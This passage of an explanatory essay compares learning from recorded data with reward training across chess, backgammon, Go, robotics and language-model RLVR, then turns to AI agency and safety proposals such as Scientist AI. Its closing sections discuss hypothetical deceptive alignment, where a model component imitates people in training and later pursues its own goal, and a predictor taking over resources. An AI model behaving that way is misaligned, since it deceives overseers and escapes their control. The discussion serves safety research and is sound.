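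*Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) tested models that had learned from scientific text written backwards. These models also did very well on BrainBench, which suggests their success doesn't depend on reading the way people do. It could come from patterns that link methods to findings across thousands of papers.

BrainBench is easier than forecasting in a laboratory because someone has already chosen the experiment and reduced the possible results to two. The altered version may also contain small clues in its wording. Journals tend to prefer clear and interesting findings, so published papers are a biased sample of experiments, and a model can benefit from learning what journals publish as well as how brains work. The experts could use the same clues, but a model that has read far more papers is probably better at using them.

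### What a predictor knows and what it writes

Shlegeris and colleagues note that GPT-2 predicts text better than people but writes less coherently. A writer needs to find only one good continuation, but a predictor has to estimate how likely every continuation is, including the bad ones, and much of what helps with this doesn't improve coherence. In the discussion of Yudkowsky's essay, the commenter Ward A added that people care mainly about a few words, such as the country after "Nairobi, the capital of", while training gives every word equal weight.

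A good predictor will also write badly when it predicts a bad writer's text. Yudkowsky compared it to an actress playing someone she knows well. She makes the mistakes that person would make, even if she is not prone to them herself.

A chess model that receives the players' ratings, as Maia-3 does, can use them to predict moves better. Suppose that in some position players rated 1000 find the right move 20% of the time, players rated 2500 find it 90% of the time, and the rest all play the same wrong move. If half the games come from each group, a model that ignores the ratings gives the right move a 55% probability and has an average loss of 0.99 bits. A model that uses the ratings can reduce this to 0.60 bits, but only by learning how much more often strong players find the move.

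If we give this better model a rating of 1000, it plays the right move only 20% of the time, and never at a temperature near zero. With a rating of 2500, it plays it 90% of the time. The model's parameters are the same in both cases, so testing it at only one setting would give a poor picture of what it has learned.

Leaving out the ratings doesn't solve the problem, because the model can infer them from the moves. Suppose it has just seen a blunder that weak players make 30% of the time and strong players make 2% of the time. The probability that the player is weak rises from 50% to

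$$\frac{0.30}{0.30+0.02} \approx 94\%,$$

and the probability of the right move falls from 55% to about 24%. The same happens if the model made the blunder itself, so one bad move can lead to weaker play afterwards.

In reply to Yudkowsky, a commenter called titotal imagined a future GPT trained on every human chess game, with computer games and games by cheats removed. He expected Stockfish to easily beat this GPT, because the GPT would learn how people play chess instead of how to win. Tom Shlomi replied that if each record named the winner before the moves, a good enough predictor could reach superhuman play when told that its side wins.

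Conditioning a predictor on winning, the same idea as in Decision Transformer, can make it favor a good move that most players miss, which a majority vote can't do. Suppose White is losing but has a sacrifice that always wins. Only one player in 200 finds it, and the others win one game in 200. About half of the games that White wins then contain the sacrifice, so conditioning a perfect predictor on a White win raises the sacrifice's probability from 0.5% to about 50%.

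But there is a limit to how much this can help over a whole game. For any complete game that ends in a win for White,

$$P(\text{game}\mid\text{White wins}) = \frac{P(\text{game})}{P(\text{White wins})}.$$

If White wins half of all recorded games, naming White as the winner only doubles the probability of each game that White won. When the model writes both sides' moves, it will therefore mostly produce ordinary human wins, many of which depend on a blunder by Black. The effect could be larger against a real opponent who plays better than anyone in the records, because human wins from those positions are rare. The model would have few such wins to learn from, and would need to have learned enough about chess to make up for this. Neither commenter offered an experiment. titotal conceded that a future GPT might beat the best human this way, but still expected it to lose to Stockfish.

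## What training on outcomes adds, and where recorded data fall short

A chess model trained on human games can learn only from what people have played, even if it is given the winner of each game in advance, whereas a program that learns from outcomes can play its own games and try moves that nobody has recorded. Researchers have used both kinds of training on backgammon, Go and mathematical reasoning, and comparing the results gives some idea of what training on outcomes adds.

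### Backgammon

In *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (1995), Tesauro compared two backgammon programs he had built. Neurogammon learned from recorded expert games. It reached a strong intermediate level and won the backgammon championship at the 1989 International Computer Olympiad. TD-Gammon learned by playing against itself.

TD-Gammon's network takes a board position and estimates how likely each side is to win. To move, the program scores every position that it could reach with its dice roll and picks the best one. As the game goes on, training shifts earlier estimates towards later ones:

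$$w_{t+1}-w_t=\alpha\,(Y_{t+1}-Y_t)\sum_{k=1}^{t}\lambda^{t-k}\,\nabla_w Y_k.$$

Here $w$ stands for the network's weights, $Y_t$ is its estimate at step $t$, $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction, and $\lambda$ sets how far back the correction reaches. If the network gives White a 60% chance of winning and a 70% chance one move later, training raises the 60% estimate and, to a lesser extent, earlier ones. At the end of the game, the actual result replaces $Y_{t+1}$.

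This is a formula for prediction, like AlphaGo Zero's. The training is still directed at outcomes, because the program uses its estimates to choose moves, and better estimates lead to better games to learn from.

At first, TD-Gammon's input was only the number of checkers at each location on the board, while Neurogammon also had handmade features that captured expert concepts. Even without those features, a TD-Gammon network that had played 200,000 games against itself was about as good as Neurogammon. Tesauro then gave TD-Gammon the same features, and it became much stronger than Neurogammon and every other earlier program. The reward may not explain all of TD-Gammon's advantage, since it could play as many games as computer time allowed, while Neurogammon had a fixed database.

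Tesauro also tested TD-Gammon against some of the best players in the world:

| Version | Games | Net points lost | Points lost per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (1991) | 51 | 13 | 0.25 |
| 2.0 (1992) | 38 | 7 | 0.18 |
| 2.1 | 40 | 1 | 0.03 |

Version 2.0 of TD-Gammon had much more training and also a short look-ahead search, so training doesn't explain the whole improvement. By these results, TD-Gammon was roughly level with the best human players. Kit Woolsey, one of the top players, thought its judgement of positions was far better than his own, and that people were still better only in small technical areas.

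TD-Gammon also changed how people play. For 30 years, nearly all experts had played certain opening rolls by moving a checker where the opponent could easily hit it. TD-Gammon's analysis favoured a different move. A few top players tried it and won tournaments, and by 1995 it had almost completely replaced the old one. A program that imitated the older games would have played the old move, and so would one that followed a majority vote among experts. The ChessFormers couldn't correct this kind of shared error.

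### Go

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes the first AlphaGo, which combined supervised learning with reinforcement learning. The researchers first trained a network on 30 million positions from human games. It predicted the human's move 57.0% of the time in positions it had not seen, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier result from other groups. They then trained a copy of the network by reinforcement learning in games against earlier versions of itself, with a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

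The reward-trained copy won more than 80% of its games against the original. Without search, it also won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program, which ran 100,000 simulations per move. The best earlier network that other researchers had trained only by supervised learning won 11% of its games against Pachi.

However, AlphaGo as a whole played better with the supervised network. AlphaGo uses the network to decide which moves its search should look at, and Silver and colleagues suggest that people choose a diverse set of promising moves, while reward training concentrates on the single best one. The search adds a bonus to each move proportional to

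$$\frac{P}{1+N},$$

where $P$ is the probability that the network gives the move and $N$ is how often the search has already tried it. Suppose two moves look equally good so far, but the second is actually better. If the network gives them probabilities of 97% and 1%, the search tries the first move about 96 times before it turns to the second. With 40% and 15%, it turns to the second after two tries. A network that is a weaker player alone can therefore be a better guide for a search.

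Reward training helped AlphaGo more in judging who was winning. Silver and colleagues first used supervised learning to train a network to predict the winners of human games from every position in each game. Neighbouring positions are nearly identical and share one result, so the network memorised the games. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones. They then had the reward-trained player play against itself and collected 30 million positions, each from a different game. A network trained on these positions by the same supervised method had errors of 0.226 on the training games and 0.234 on new ones, so it had memorised very little.

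AlphaGo Zero trained without human games. Its network beat one of the same design that had learned from human moves, even though that second network was better at predicting both the moves and the winners of professional games.

AlphaGo Zero's 100–0 win over the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol is a less useful comparison, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network design. Silver and colleagues tested the effect of design separately by training four networks on the same fixed set of AlphaGo Zero's games. A newer type of layer raised AlphaGo's rating by more than 600 Elo points, and combining its two networks into one added about 600 more.

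Human data don't necessarily limit a program if reward training follows. AlphaGo Master used nearly the same method as AlphaGo Zero but also used human games and hand-designed features. It beat top professionals 60–0 in online games but lost 89–11 to the fully trained AlphaGo Zero.

Much of AlphaGo Zero's strength also comes from search during play. The full program was rated 5,185, while its network, playing its most probable move without search, was rated 3,055. That is slightly below the 3,144 of the AlphaGo version that beat the European champion in 2015.

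### Errors that compound

Unlike a weather forecast, which doesn't affect the weather, a Go player's move changes the position he faces next. Gao and colleagues point out that a robot's actions also change what it observes next, and that a failure can leave it in a state from which it can't continue its original plan.

Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell worked out in 2010 what this means for imitation. Suppose a model makes a mistake with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step, as long as it is in the kind of situation that its demonstrator also met. If it always recovers at once, it makes $\varepsilon T$ mistakes on average over $T$ steps. In the worst case, its first mistake takes it somewhere the demonstrator never went. Its training data contain nothing about such situations, so it may get every later step wrong as well. A mistake at step $t$ then spoils all $T-t+1$ remaining steps, and the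 expected number of spoiled steps is at most

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon\,(T-t+1)=\varepsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2},$$

which grows in proportion to $\varepsilon T^2$. For a model that makes one mistake in 1,000 steps, the exact averages are:

| Length of task | Spoiled steps if it recovers at once | Spoiled steps if it never recovers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 steps | 0.1 | 4.9 |
| 1,000 steps | 1 | 368 |

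Good drivers, for example, stay near the middle of the lane, so recordings of them rarely show how to steer back from the edge of the road. If a model trained on these recordings makes a small steering error and drifts towards the edge, it has seen few examples of how to recover, and adding more recordings of good driving hardly helps.

In most tasks, mistakes do less damage than in the worst case. The chess models trained on club players' moves can play whole games, probably in part because club players often get into bad positions and play on, so the training data include examples of how to continue after a mistake.

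In 2011, Ross, Bagnell and Geoffrey Gordon proposed a remedy called DAgger. The model acts, the demonstrator says what he would have done in each situation the model reached, and the model trains on these answers too. If the demonstrator can recover from the model's mistakes, the expected loss again grows in proportion to the number of steps, $T$.

DAgger uses no reward, but it isn't supervised prediction as defined here, because the model's outputs determine which situations enter the dataset. It suggests that some of the benefit of trial and error comes from practising in the situations a model actually gets into, even without a reward. GraphCast gets a similar benefit when it learns to forecast from its own imperfect forecasts.

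### Tasks that people can't demonstrate

DAgger requires a demonstrator who knows what to do. Song, Mittal and Jain (2026), in *Learning Beyond What Humans Can Demonstrate*, studied three tasks in which people controlled a two-armed robot through a virtual reality headset and nearly always failed. One was to carry a plate with eight small round tomatoes to a raised surface. Another was to pass a marker from one gripper to the other and stand it upright on a table. In the third, the robot had to pour wine from a bottle into a glass that it held in its other hand. In ten tries at each task, the operators succeeded zero times, once and zero times. (They could presumably do all three with their own hands.)

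The operators could still tell what was going wrong, for example that the plate tilted too far. Song and colleagues had a coding agent, an AI system that writes programs, turn such problems into "guardrails", rules that adjust the operator's commands before the robot carries them out. After every ten tries, the agent studied the videos and logs and revised its rules. In nine of the ten tries in one round of the marker task, the robot got the marker upright but knocked it over as the gripper let go. The agent added a rule that holds the gripper still while it opens and then lets it move only slowly upwards.

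With the best guardrails, the operators succeeded seven, nine and nine times out of ten. With guardrails written by human experts, they succeeded two, six and six times. The researchers then trained a model to imitate the commands that the robot had actually carried out, including those from failed attempts. With the guardrails still active, the model succeeded seven, six and six times out of ten. Without them, it succeeded zero, four and four times. With only ten trials, seven successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%.

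The model received no reward, so the lack of usable human demonstrations didn't make reinforcement learning necessary. But the demonstrator was in effect a person together with a program, and the program had been improved by trial and error. The coding agent learned from successes and failures, and the researchers kept the version of the guardrails with the highest success rate.

A single agent can also learn from both demonstrations and reward. *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) describes an agent that observes which situations an imperfect expert passed through, but not the expert's actions. The agent works out the actions by exploring, and switches from following the expert to using its own experience when that looks more promising. It earned up to 130% more reward than DQN, which learns from reward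 alone, and could surpass the expert.

### Language models and checkable problems

Developers now often train language models with a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. The model writes out a solution to a problem, and a program gives a reward of 1 if the final answer is correct or the code passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes RLVR as the main force behind reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1. In one of the paper's training runs, RLVR raised the share of training problems that a model solved on the first try from 26.1% to 42.5%.

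Such a gain could mean that the model has learned to solve new problems, or that it now reliably solves problems it could already solve occasionally. To tell these apart, Yue and colleagues used a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ tries. If the chance of success on one try is $p$, the chance of at least one success is $1-(1-p)^k$. Suppose a test has two problems, and training changes the model's chances as follows:

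| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Problem A, one try | 10% | 90% |
| Problem B, one try | 1% | 0% |
| Average, one try | 5.5% | 45% |
| Average, at least one success in 256 tries | 96% | 50% |

The trained model is much better on one try, but it has lost the ability to solve problem B.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and image-based problems. The reward-trained models did better with one try per problem, but the base models they were trained from caught up and overtook them with tens or hundreds of tries. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems within 128 tries than its reward-trained version. In the run that raised first-try success to 42.5%, the share of problems solved within 256 tries fell as training went on.

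Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to school mathematics problems that the models rarely got right. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 problems it had answered correctly, and the reward-trained model for 23 of 25. The pattern was the same in programming, where guessing is nearly impossible because a solution has to pass every test. The base models also gave high probabilities to the solutions that the reward-trained models wrote. The researchers concluded that the training had made the models better at finding solutions they could already produce, but had not taught them new ways to reason.

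Supervised training did extend the range of problems a model could solve. A model trained on DeepSeek-R1's written solutions solved more problems than its base model at every number of tries. But reward training had helped produce DeepSeek-R1's ability, which this model then learned by prediction, much as the Atari model learned Breakout from DQN.

Whether training counts as creating an ability or surfacing one also depends on the length of the task. Suppose a job takes ten correct steps in a row, and training raises the chance of getting each one right from 30% to 90%. The chance of finishing the job rises from $0.3^{10}$, about 6 in a million, to $0.9^{10}$, about 35%. The base model can do every step, but it would almost certainly fail the whole job even with 256 tries. By the pass@k standard, training has created the ability to do the job but only surfaced the ability to do each step.

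### Replies to Yue and colleagues

Later work has offered several explanations for the narrowing. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), one of the more optimistic replies, starts from the fact that under the standard method a model learns nothing from a problem when all its attempts fail. With eight attempts per problem, as in Yue and colleagues' comparison of algorithms, a model that solves a problem 1% of the time will fail all eight in about 92% of cases, so the hardest problems contribute least to training. The paper proposes a curriculum that changes which problems the model trains on, so that it can gradually progress to the hardest ones.

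According to *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026), reward training helps when the model's most common answer is correct, but can do harm when the model can produce the correct answer but gives another more often. The paper's method keeps these less common correct answers from being lost, but doesn't add new ones. To add them, the paper recommends approaches such as learning from a stronger model, search or a curriculum.

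*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) disputes the claim that ordinary reward training adds nothing new. Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 tries became solvable during training, though the model increasingly lost the ability to solve others. This result needs some caution, because a model that solves a problem once in 1,000 tries on average has a 77% chance of failing all 256. If researchers select problems the model failed every time and test them again, some will appear newly solvable by luck.

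A second experiment in the same work avoids this difficulty. Training only on problems with no successes in eight attempts raised the share of all test problems solved within 256 attempts above the base model's, while training on easier problems could lower it. This suggests that much of the narrowing comes from continued training on problems the model already solves.

*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) offers another explanation for the narrowing, which is that models often see correct solutions to the same questions during supervised fine-tuning, so the reward training that follows mostly refines what they have already learned. When the researchers instead applied reward training directly to a model that had only learned to predict text, the model solved more problems than before, both on the first try and within 32 tries. This can't be the whole explanation, because Yue and colleagues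 also skipped supervised fine-tuning in their mathematics experiments and still found narrowing. They also allowed many more than 32 tries, and the base models often solved more problems than the reward-trained models only when the number of tries was high.

Researchers still disagreed in late 2026, and *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) describes the question as open. It finds that reward training often changes a model's internal features very little. It also reports that the range of problems a model can solve shrinks whichever problems it trains on, but explains why long training can widen that range in unfamiliar subjects, where the base model starts out weak. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) studies arithmetic errors and finds that reward training changes which answers the model outputs, but not how it represents the errors internally.

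The effect of reward training may depend on what the model can already do, which would help reconcile these results. Reward training seems mostly to make the model more reliable on familiar problems, often while reducing the variety of its solutions. It can also add new solutions on problems that are almost too hard for the model, if something helps the model achieve its first successes. Yue and colleagues' largest model had 32 billion parameters, and they left open whether a model trained for much longer would eventually overtake the base model.

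### Why a reward can help at all

A judge trained on a fixed set of preference pairs can't contain more information about those preferences than the pairs do. But tuning a model on the judge's scores usually works better than tuning it on the pairs directly. Swamy and colleagues argue that this is because judging is easier to learn than writing.

Checking a completed sudoku takes a few short rules, while filling one in takes much more skill. When answers are this much simpler to judge than to produce, a learner can find a good way to score them from fairly few examples, and then only has to consider ways of producing answers that would score highly. Swamy and colleagues tested this by asking for two-word summaries, which are hardly more difficult to write than to judge, and the advantage of training on fresh, scored answers disappeared.

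Judging is simpler still for checkable problems, because a program only has to compare the final answer with the correct one. The checker also adds information that a fixed set of worked solutions lacks, because it can test whether a solution nobody has written before leads to the right answer.

### Thousands of variables and weak predictions

The Fragile Families Challenge looks like evidence against the sufficiency claim, because its predictions were weak despite rich data. Matthew Salganik and colleagues, who published the results in 2020, gave 160 teams data on 4,242 American families, with 12,942 variables per family, covering each child from birth to age nine. The teams had to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted.

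The organisers scored predictions by $R^2$, the fraction by which a model reduces squared error compared with always predicting the average. The best models reached about 0.2 for school grades and for material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. Even an $R^2$ of 0.2 makes the typical error only about 11% smaller than always predicting the average would, since $\sqrt{0.8}\approx 0.89$. A simple regression on four variables did almost as well as the best models.

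Weak predictions can have several causes. Let $y$ be the outcome, $\hat y$ the prediction, $x$ everything in the survey, and $u$ everything that someone could have measured but didn't. The average squared error is then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(y|x,u)\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[y|x,u]\,\big|\,x\big)\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[(\mathbb{E}[y|x]-\hat y)^2\big].$$

The terms stand, in order, for chance that no measurement could remove, for missing variables, and for what the model failed to learn from the data it had. A parent losing a job because a factory burns down may be chance. A child's grades might improve because a neighbour starts helping with homework, which a more thorough survey could have recorded. If the survey did record the help, but too few families had such a neighbour for a model to learn its effect, the error comes from having too few examples.

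The Challenge couldn't measure these parts separately. Salganik and colleagues found that errors depended strongly on which family a model was predicting and only weakly on the method, so a better algorithm would probably not have helped much. But a shortage of families would have hurt every method in the same way. The data recorded a lot about each family but provided few examples to learn from. Only half of the families were available for training, which gave about 2,100 examples with nearly 13,000 variables each. By comparison, ChessBench has about 530 million positions, and ERA5 has about 57,000 snapshots of the atmosphere, each showing the same physics at work in a million places.

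More data could help show why the models' predictions were wrong. If doubling the number of families reduced the error, the models had lacked examples, and if new kinds of measurement reduced it, they had lacked relevant variables. If neither did, the outcomes would look unpredictable, for people as well as for models.

The Challenge therefore isn't a clear counterexample to the sufficiency claim. Its main comparison was also with a simple regression, not with people, and a weak prediction may still be better than a social worker's. The weather experiment that removed strong storms from the training data is a clearer case of failure, because the researchers knew exactly what was missing.

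Reward training wouldn't have solved the teams' problem, because they couldn't rerun the children's lives to generate more data. Tesauro noted that a program can generate nearly unlimited experience of a game, while someone studying a financial market may have only a fixed amount of historical data. An agent that could intervene in the families' lives might predict evictions better, for instance by paying the rent, but it would then be changing the outcome it was supposed to predict.

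### Reward training as a source of data

Silver and Sutton present experience mainly as a new source of data. They argue that models have nearly exhausted the useful human data in fields such as mathematics and programming, and that any fixed method of producing artificial data would soon fall behind an improving model. They conclude that new data must come from the model's interaction with its environment and improve as the model does. If this is right, rich data and agency aren't really competing explanations of superhuman performance, because reward training is one way to get rich data.

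Two networks learned from existing games without receiving any reward themselves. AlphaGo's network for judging positions learned by supervised prediction once its designers had enough games from the reward-trained player. Monroe and colleagues' chess network learned from a fixed set of Leela's games and surpassed the network that had helped produce them.

The same view may explain why self-play led to new strategies in Go, while reward training has often only made language models more reliable. AlphaGo Zero learned from moves that its search had improved, so each round of games included better moves than its network would have chosen alone. In standard RLVR, a language model learns from its own unaided attempts, which mostly use abilities it already has.

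Useful data can be hard to find, and describing reward training only as a source of data leaves this out. A typical Go position has about 250 legal moves, so random play has about a 1 in $10^{24}$ chance of following a particular sequence of ten moves. No collection of random games would contain much good play. AlphaGo Zero's games became worth learning from because search and training on wins and losses kept improving its play.

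This method also needs an environment in which attempts take few resources and results are easy to check. A computer can simulate games of Go and backgammon and determine who won, and it can often check answers to mathematics problems. Training robots is harder. Gao and colleagues note that each real attempt takes time, equipment and often human help, and that a failure may break something.

A network's training may look the same whether its examples came from a laboratory or from a reward-trained player, so the contrast between data and agency is less sharp for the finished network. The contrast remains for the whole process, because someone or something had to obtain the examples. AlphaFold learned from proteins that biologists had chosen to study and sequences that natural selection had already filtered. AlphaGo Zero had to produce its own games by trying to win, because nobody had recorded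 games of the necessary quality.

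## What success without reward shows about agency and safety

A network can learn from a reward-trained player's games without receiving any reward itself, so its training method alone doesn't tell us whether it behaves like an agent. Three questions need separate answers:

1. Did training score the model's own outputs by their results?
2. Does the model work out sequences of future actions internally?
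3. Does anyone use its outputs to choose actions?

The answers can differ. A chess network that never received a reward, for instance, can still choose moves.

### From predictor to player

The network that Ruoss and colleagues trained on Stockfish's evaluations takes a position and a move and estimates the chance of winning. A chess website could use it only to mark the blunders in finished games. To make it play, a programmer adds roughly one line of code:

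```
move = max(legal_moves, key=lambda m: win_chance(position, m))
```

This line picks the legal move with the highest estimate. If the programmer writes `min` instead of `max`, the same network plays to lose. The player's goal therefore comes from the added line, which uses the network's estimates of which moves lead to winning.

The same step works for any model that predicts the results of actions, such as the profit a shop would make at each possible price. So answering no to the first question gives little assurance about the third.

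### Look-ahead inside a chess network

A network could estimate a move's value by recognising patterns or by looking ahead to the moves that follow. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) tested for look-ahead in a Leela Chess Zero network that gives each legal move a probability. They ran the network without Leela's search, so any look-ahead had to happen within one pass through its 15 layers.

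The test set contains about 22,500 puzzles that this network solves and a weaker one doesn't. In one, White gives up a knight on g6, a pawn has to take it, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. The network keeps separate internal values for each of the 64 squares, so if it looks ahead, it might store information about the rook move at h4 before White has moved.

In the first experiment, Jenner and colleagues slightly altered each position so that the best move changed, then copied the network's internal values for one square from the altered position into the original. Doing this in layer 10 for the square where the player's second move would land reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, which would lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Doing it for the most sensitive square with no obvious role reduced the log odds by only 0.55.

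They also found a component that often carries information from the square of the player's second move back to the square of the first. Zeroing a single number in this component, out of about 1.5 million similar numbers in the network, could lower a 50% probability to 18% or less in over a tenth of the puzzles. A simple classifier reading the network's internal values predicted where the player's second move would land with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a network with random parameters.

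The training data came from self-play. According to Jenner and colleagues, this network learned by supervised prediction, with labels taken from an earlier Leela model's look-ahead search. A network that does some of that search internally should predict the labels better. This finding doesn't show that a network would learn to look ahead from club players' moves. Jenner and colleagues think Ruoss and colleagues' network may also look ahead, but its labels came from a search too.

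Later studies extended the finding. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found traces of the player's third and fourth moves, though the fourth was hard to read. It also found that the network considers more than one line of play, and that disrupting the squares involved in one line often made the network choose another. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found that a Leela network processes different candidate moves largely in parallel.

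Internal look-ahead doesn't always determine the move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off the move the network would choose after each layer and found 8,648 difficult puzzles in which a middle layer had the solution but the final output didn't. Most of these solutions involved a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quiet move instead. The researchers recovered 71.7% of the lost solutions by pushing the network's internal values away from safe play. In 97% of these puzzles, the network's own estimate of who would win was higher after the correct move than after the move it chose. A one-line rule that compared the two estimates would have picked the correct move in those cases, so a program around a network can act on the network's look-ahead more consistently than the network does alone.

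Language models may plan too, over much shorter distances. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which Claude 3.5 Haiku had to write a line rhyming with "grab it". Before the model started the line, its internal values already represented "rabbit" and "habit". The line normally ended with "rabbit", but when researchers suppressed the representation of "rabbit", it ended with "habit".

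Researchers disagree about how common this is. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence of planning in 23 open-weight models. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) could read the coming rhyme from the internal values of models in three families, but only one model, Gemma-3-27B, used that information to write the line. According to *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025), how far ahead models compute depends on the task. Choosing a rhyme a few words early is very weak evidence of goals about the outside world.

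### Tools, oracles and Scientist AI

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then co-director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed that developers build powerful AI as a tool. His example was Google Maps, which calculates a good route and shows it to the driver. An agent would calculate the route and then drive it. One worry about tool and oracle AI is that a very capable system might have goals of its own and choose its answers to serve them.

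Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, proposed a system called Scientist AI that they hope would never develop such goals. One part generates theories that explain the data, and another uses them to answer questions with probabilities. Yoshua Bengio now leads its development at LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal. LawZero's *Research* page describes agency as a combination of intelligence, goal-directedness and the means to act, each a matter of degree. Scientist AI is meant to have a lot of intelligence but very little goal-directedness or means to act.

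In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues warn that a model trained only to imitate people, through supervised prediction, could still reach superhuman ability, because many copies can run in parallel and exchange information quickly. Such a model could be dangerous if it also imitated ordinary human self-preservation. They therefore want a model that explains what people write instead of continuing it.

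In July 2026 the project published a formal safety case, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), which describes two main requirements. The first is that the data separate claims from facts. If a web page says that a drug cures migraine, the dataset records that someone made this claim. Whether the drug works is a separate, hidden fact, and the model has to estimate its probability. A user can then ask whether the drug works rather than what people would say about it. The approach depends on the model learning to judge facts in subjects where nearly all its data are claims. The paper treats this as an assumption to test.

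The second requirement is consequence-invariance, which means that nothing in training may favour a predictor because of what happens after someone uses its predictions. This rules out rewarding a predictor for results and, less obviously, releasing several versions of a model and keeping the one whose forecasts came true most often.

The central result is a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

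$$P(\text{dangerous}) \le C \times R.$$

To find $R$, we group randomly initialised predictors by how well they fit the training objective and take the largest share of dangerous ones in any group. $C$ is the largest factor by which training can multiply such a share. For illustration, if $R$ were one in a billion and $C$ were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million.

Bengio and colleagues argue that $R$ is small because the harms they consider require many coordinated errors, and that $C$ is small because training doesn't directly push towards those errors. The Leela network shows why the claim about $C$ matters. Almost no random network looks ahead in chess, but training produced one that does, because look-ahead improves its predictions. Coordinated underestimates of harm should make predictions worse, but they could come with an internal structure that makes predictions better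 overall. The bound can't rule this out without an assumption about $C$.

The safety case covers goals that arise inside the predictor. It doesn't cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or agents built around the predictor. It also sets requirements for preparing the data but doesn't give a finished method. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says the team proposes experiments to test the assumptions. Later that month, LawZero (2026) announced that NVIDIA had donated computing resources to train and evaluate core parts of the system at scale.

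### Why people turn tools into agents

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, answered the tool proposal in a 2016 essay, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. He argues that a tool that waits for a person to approve each step is slower than an agent, so users have an economic reason to remove the person. He also argues that agency improves learning, because a system that chooses which data to collect and which calculations to run can learn more from the same resources.

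Protein and weather models support the tool side in one respect. Biologists can look up a predicted structure and decide what to do with it. Hurricane forecasters read Google's model alongside many others, and officials decide whether to order an evacuation. It is hard to see how the ability to act would make either prediction more accurate once the data are available.

Protein design supports Branwen's argument. AlphaFold's input is a sequence, which a designer can choose. Researchers have built programs that change a sequence a little, run AlphaFold, keep the change if the predicted shape is closer to the one they want, and repeat this thousands of times. GraphCast is harder to use this way because its input is the state of the atmosphere, which nobody can choose. But an electricity company could connect GraphCast's forecasts to a program that decides how much wind power to sell.

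Branwen's second argument applies where data are scarce. AlphaFold could learn from an archive biologists had already built, but far fewer RNA structures have been measured, and someone has to decide which to measure next. Bengio and colleagues reply that probabilistic predictions can guide the choice of experiments without a reward-trained agent. A program that picks the experiment expected to yield the most information still chooses an action for its result, although its goal is narrow and people can read it in the code.

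That readability is an advantage of adding agency afterwards. Anyone can see whether the chess program uses `max` or `min`, but a goal that training has put into a network's parameters is much harder to find. Scientist AI relies on this advantage. Its predictor takes no actions, and separate code that people can inspect handles searches and other tools. A guardrail in that code uses the predictor to estimate the chance of harm and blocks actions that look too risky. LawZero says its research now includes extending the system to agents, which suggests that even an organisation founded on non-agentic AI sees a need for systems that act.

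### Are imitators of people safe?

Cohen and Hutter (2025) base a different argument for safety on what human labels contain. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* points out that no person has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few people who did would accept human extinction. A program that took control and then let everyone die would be a poor imitation of a person on both counts. Training pushes an imitator towards behaviour indistinguishable from a human's, so an advanced imitator probably wouldn't cause extinction. The argument doesn't cover smaller harms, which people cause all the time.

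Cohen and Hutter then answer six objections. Three of them involve a part of the imitator that pursues a goal.

Yudkowsky suggested in 2008 that good prediction requires deciding what to think about. The part of the predictor that makes those decisions would aim at accuracy, and could become more accurate by taking over the world's resources. Cohen and Hutter reply that this part has only ever affected a calculation inside a computer, and its job ends with the calculation. The simplest model of its own effects therefore covers only that calculation. It may need detailed knowledge of the outside world to predict people, but it doesn't need to model how its own choices could change that world.

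In 2023 Yudkowsky argued that a program that can simulate a person planning must contain the ability to plan. Cohen and Hutter accept this, but reply that a planning routine needs someone to give it a goal and a set of actions, and that its plan has no effect until something carries it out. For example, an imitator can simulate a person planning to build a computer factory without building one. The Leela results fit this reply, because the network's look-ahead affects only which chess move it outputs.

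The third objection is deceptive alignment, which Cohen and Hutter adapt from a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. A part of the model with its own goal might imitate people well during training, so that training doesn't change it, and pursue its goal later. Cohen and Hutter answer that such a part has no reason to represent a future beyond the current calculation. They add that its only useful function during training would be to approve the output of whatever part does the imitating. A fixed "yes" could do the same, so training should gradually remove the deceptive part.

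The remaining objections suppose that the imitator learns a wrong explanation of its data:

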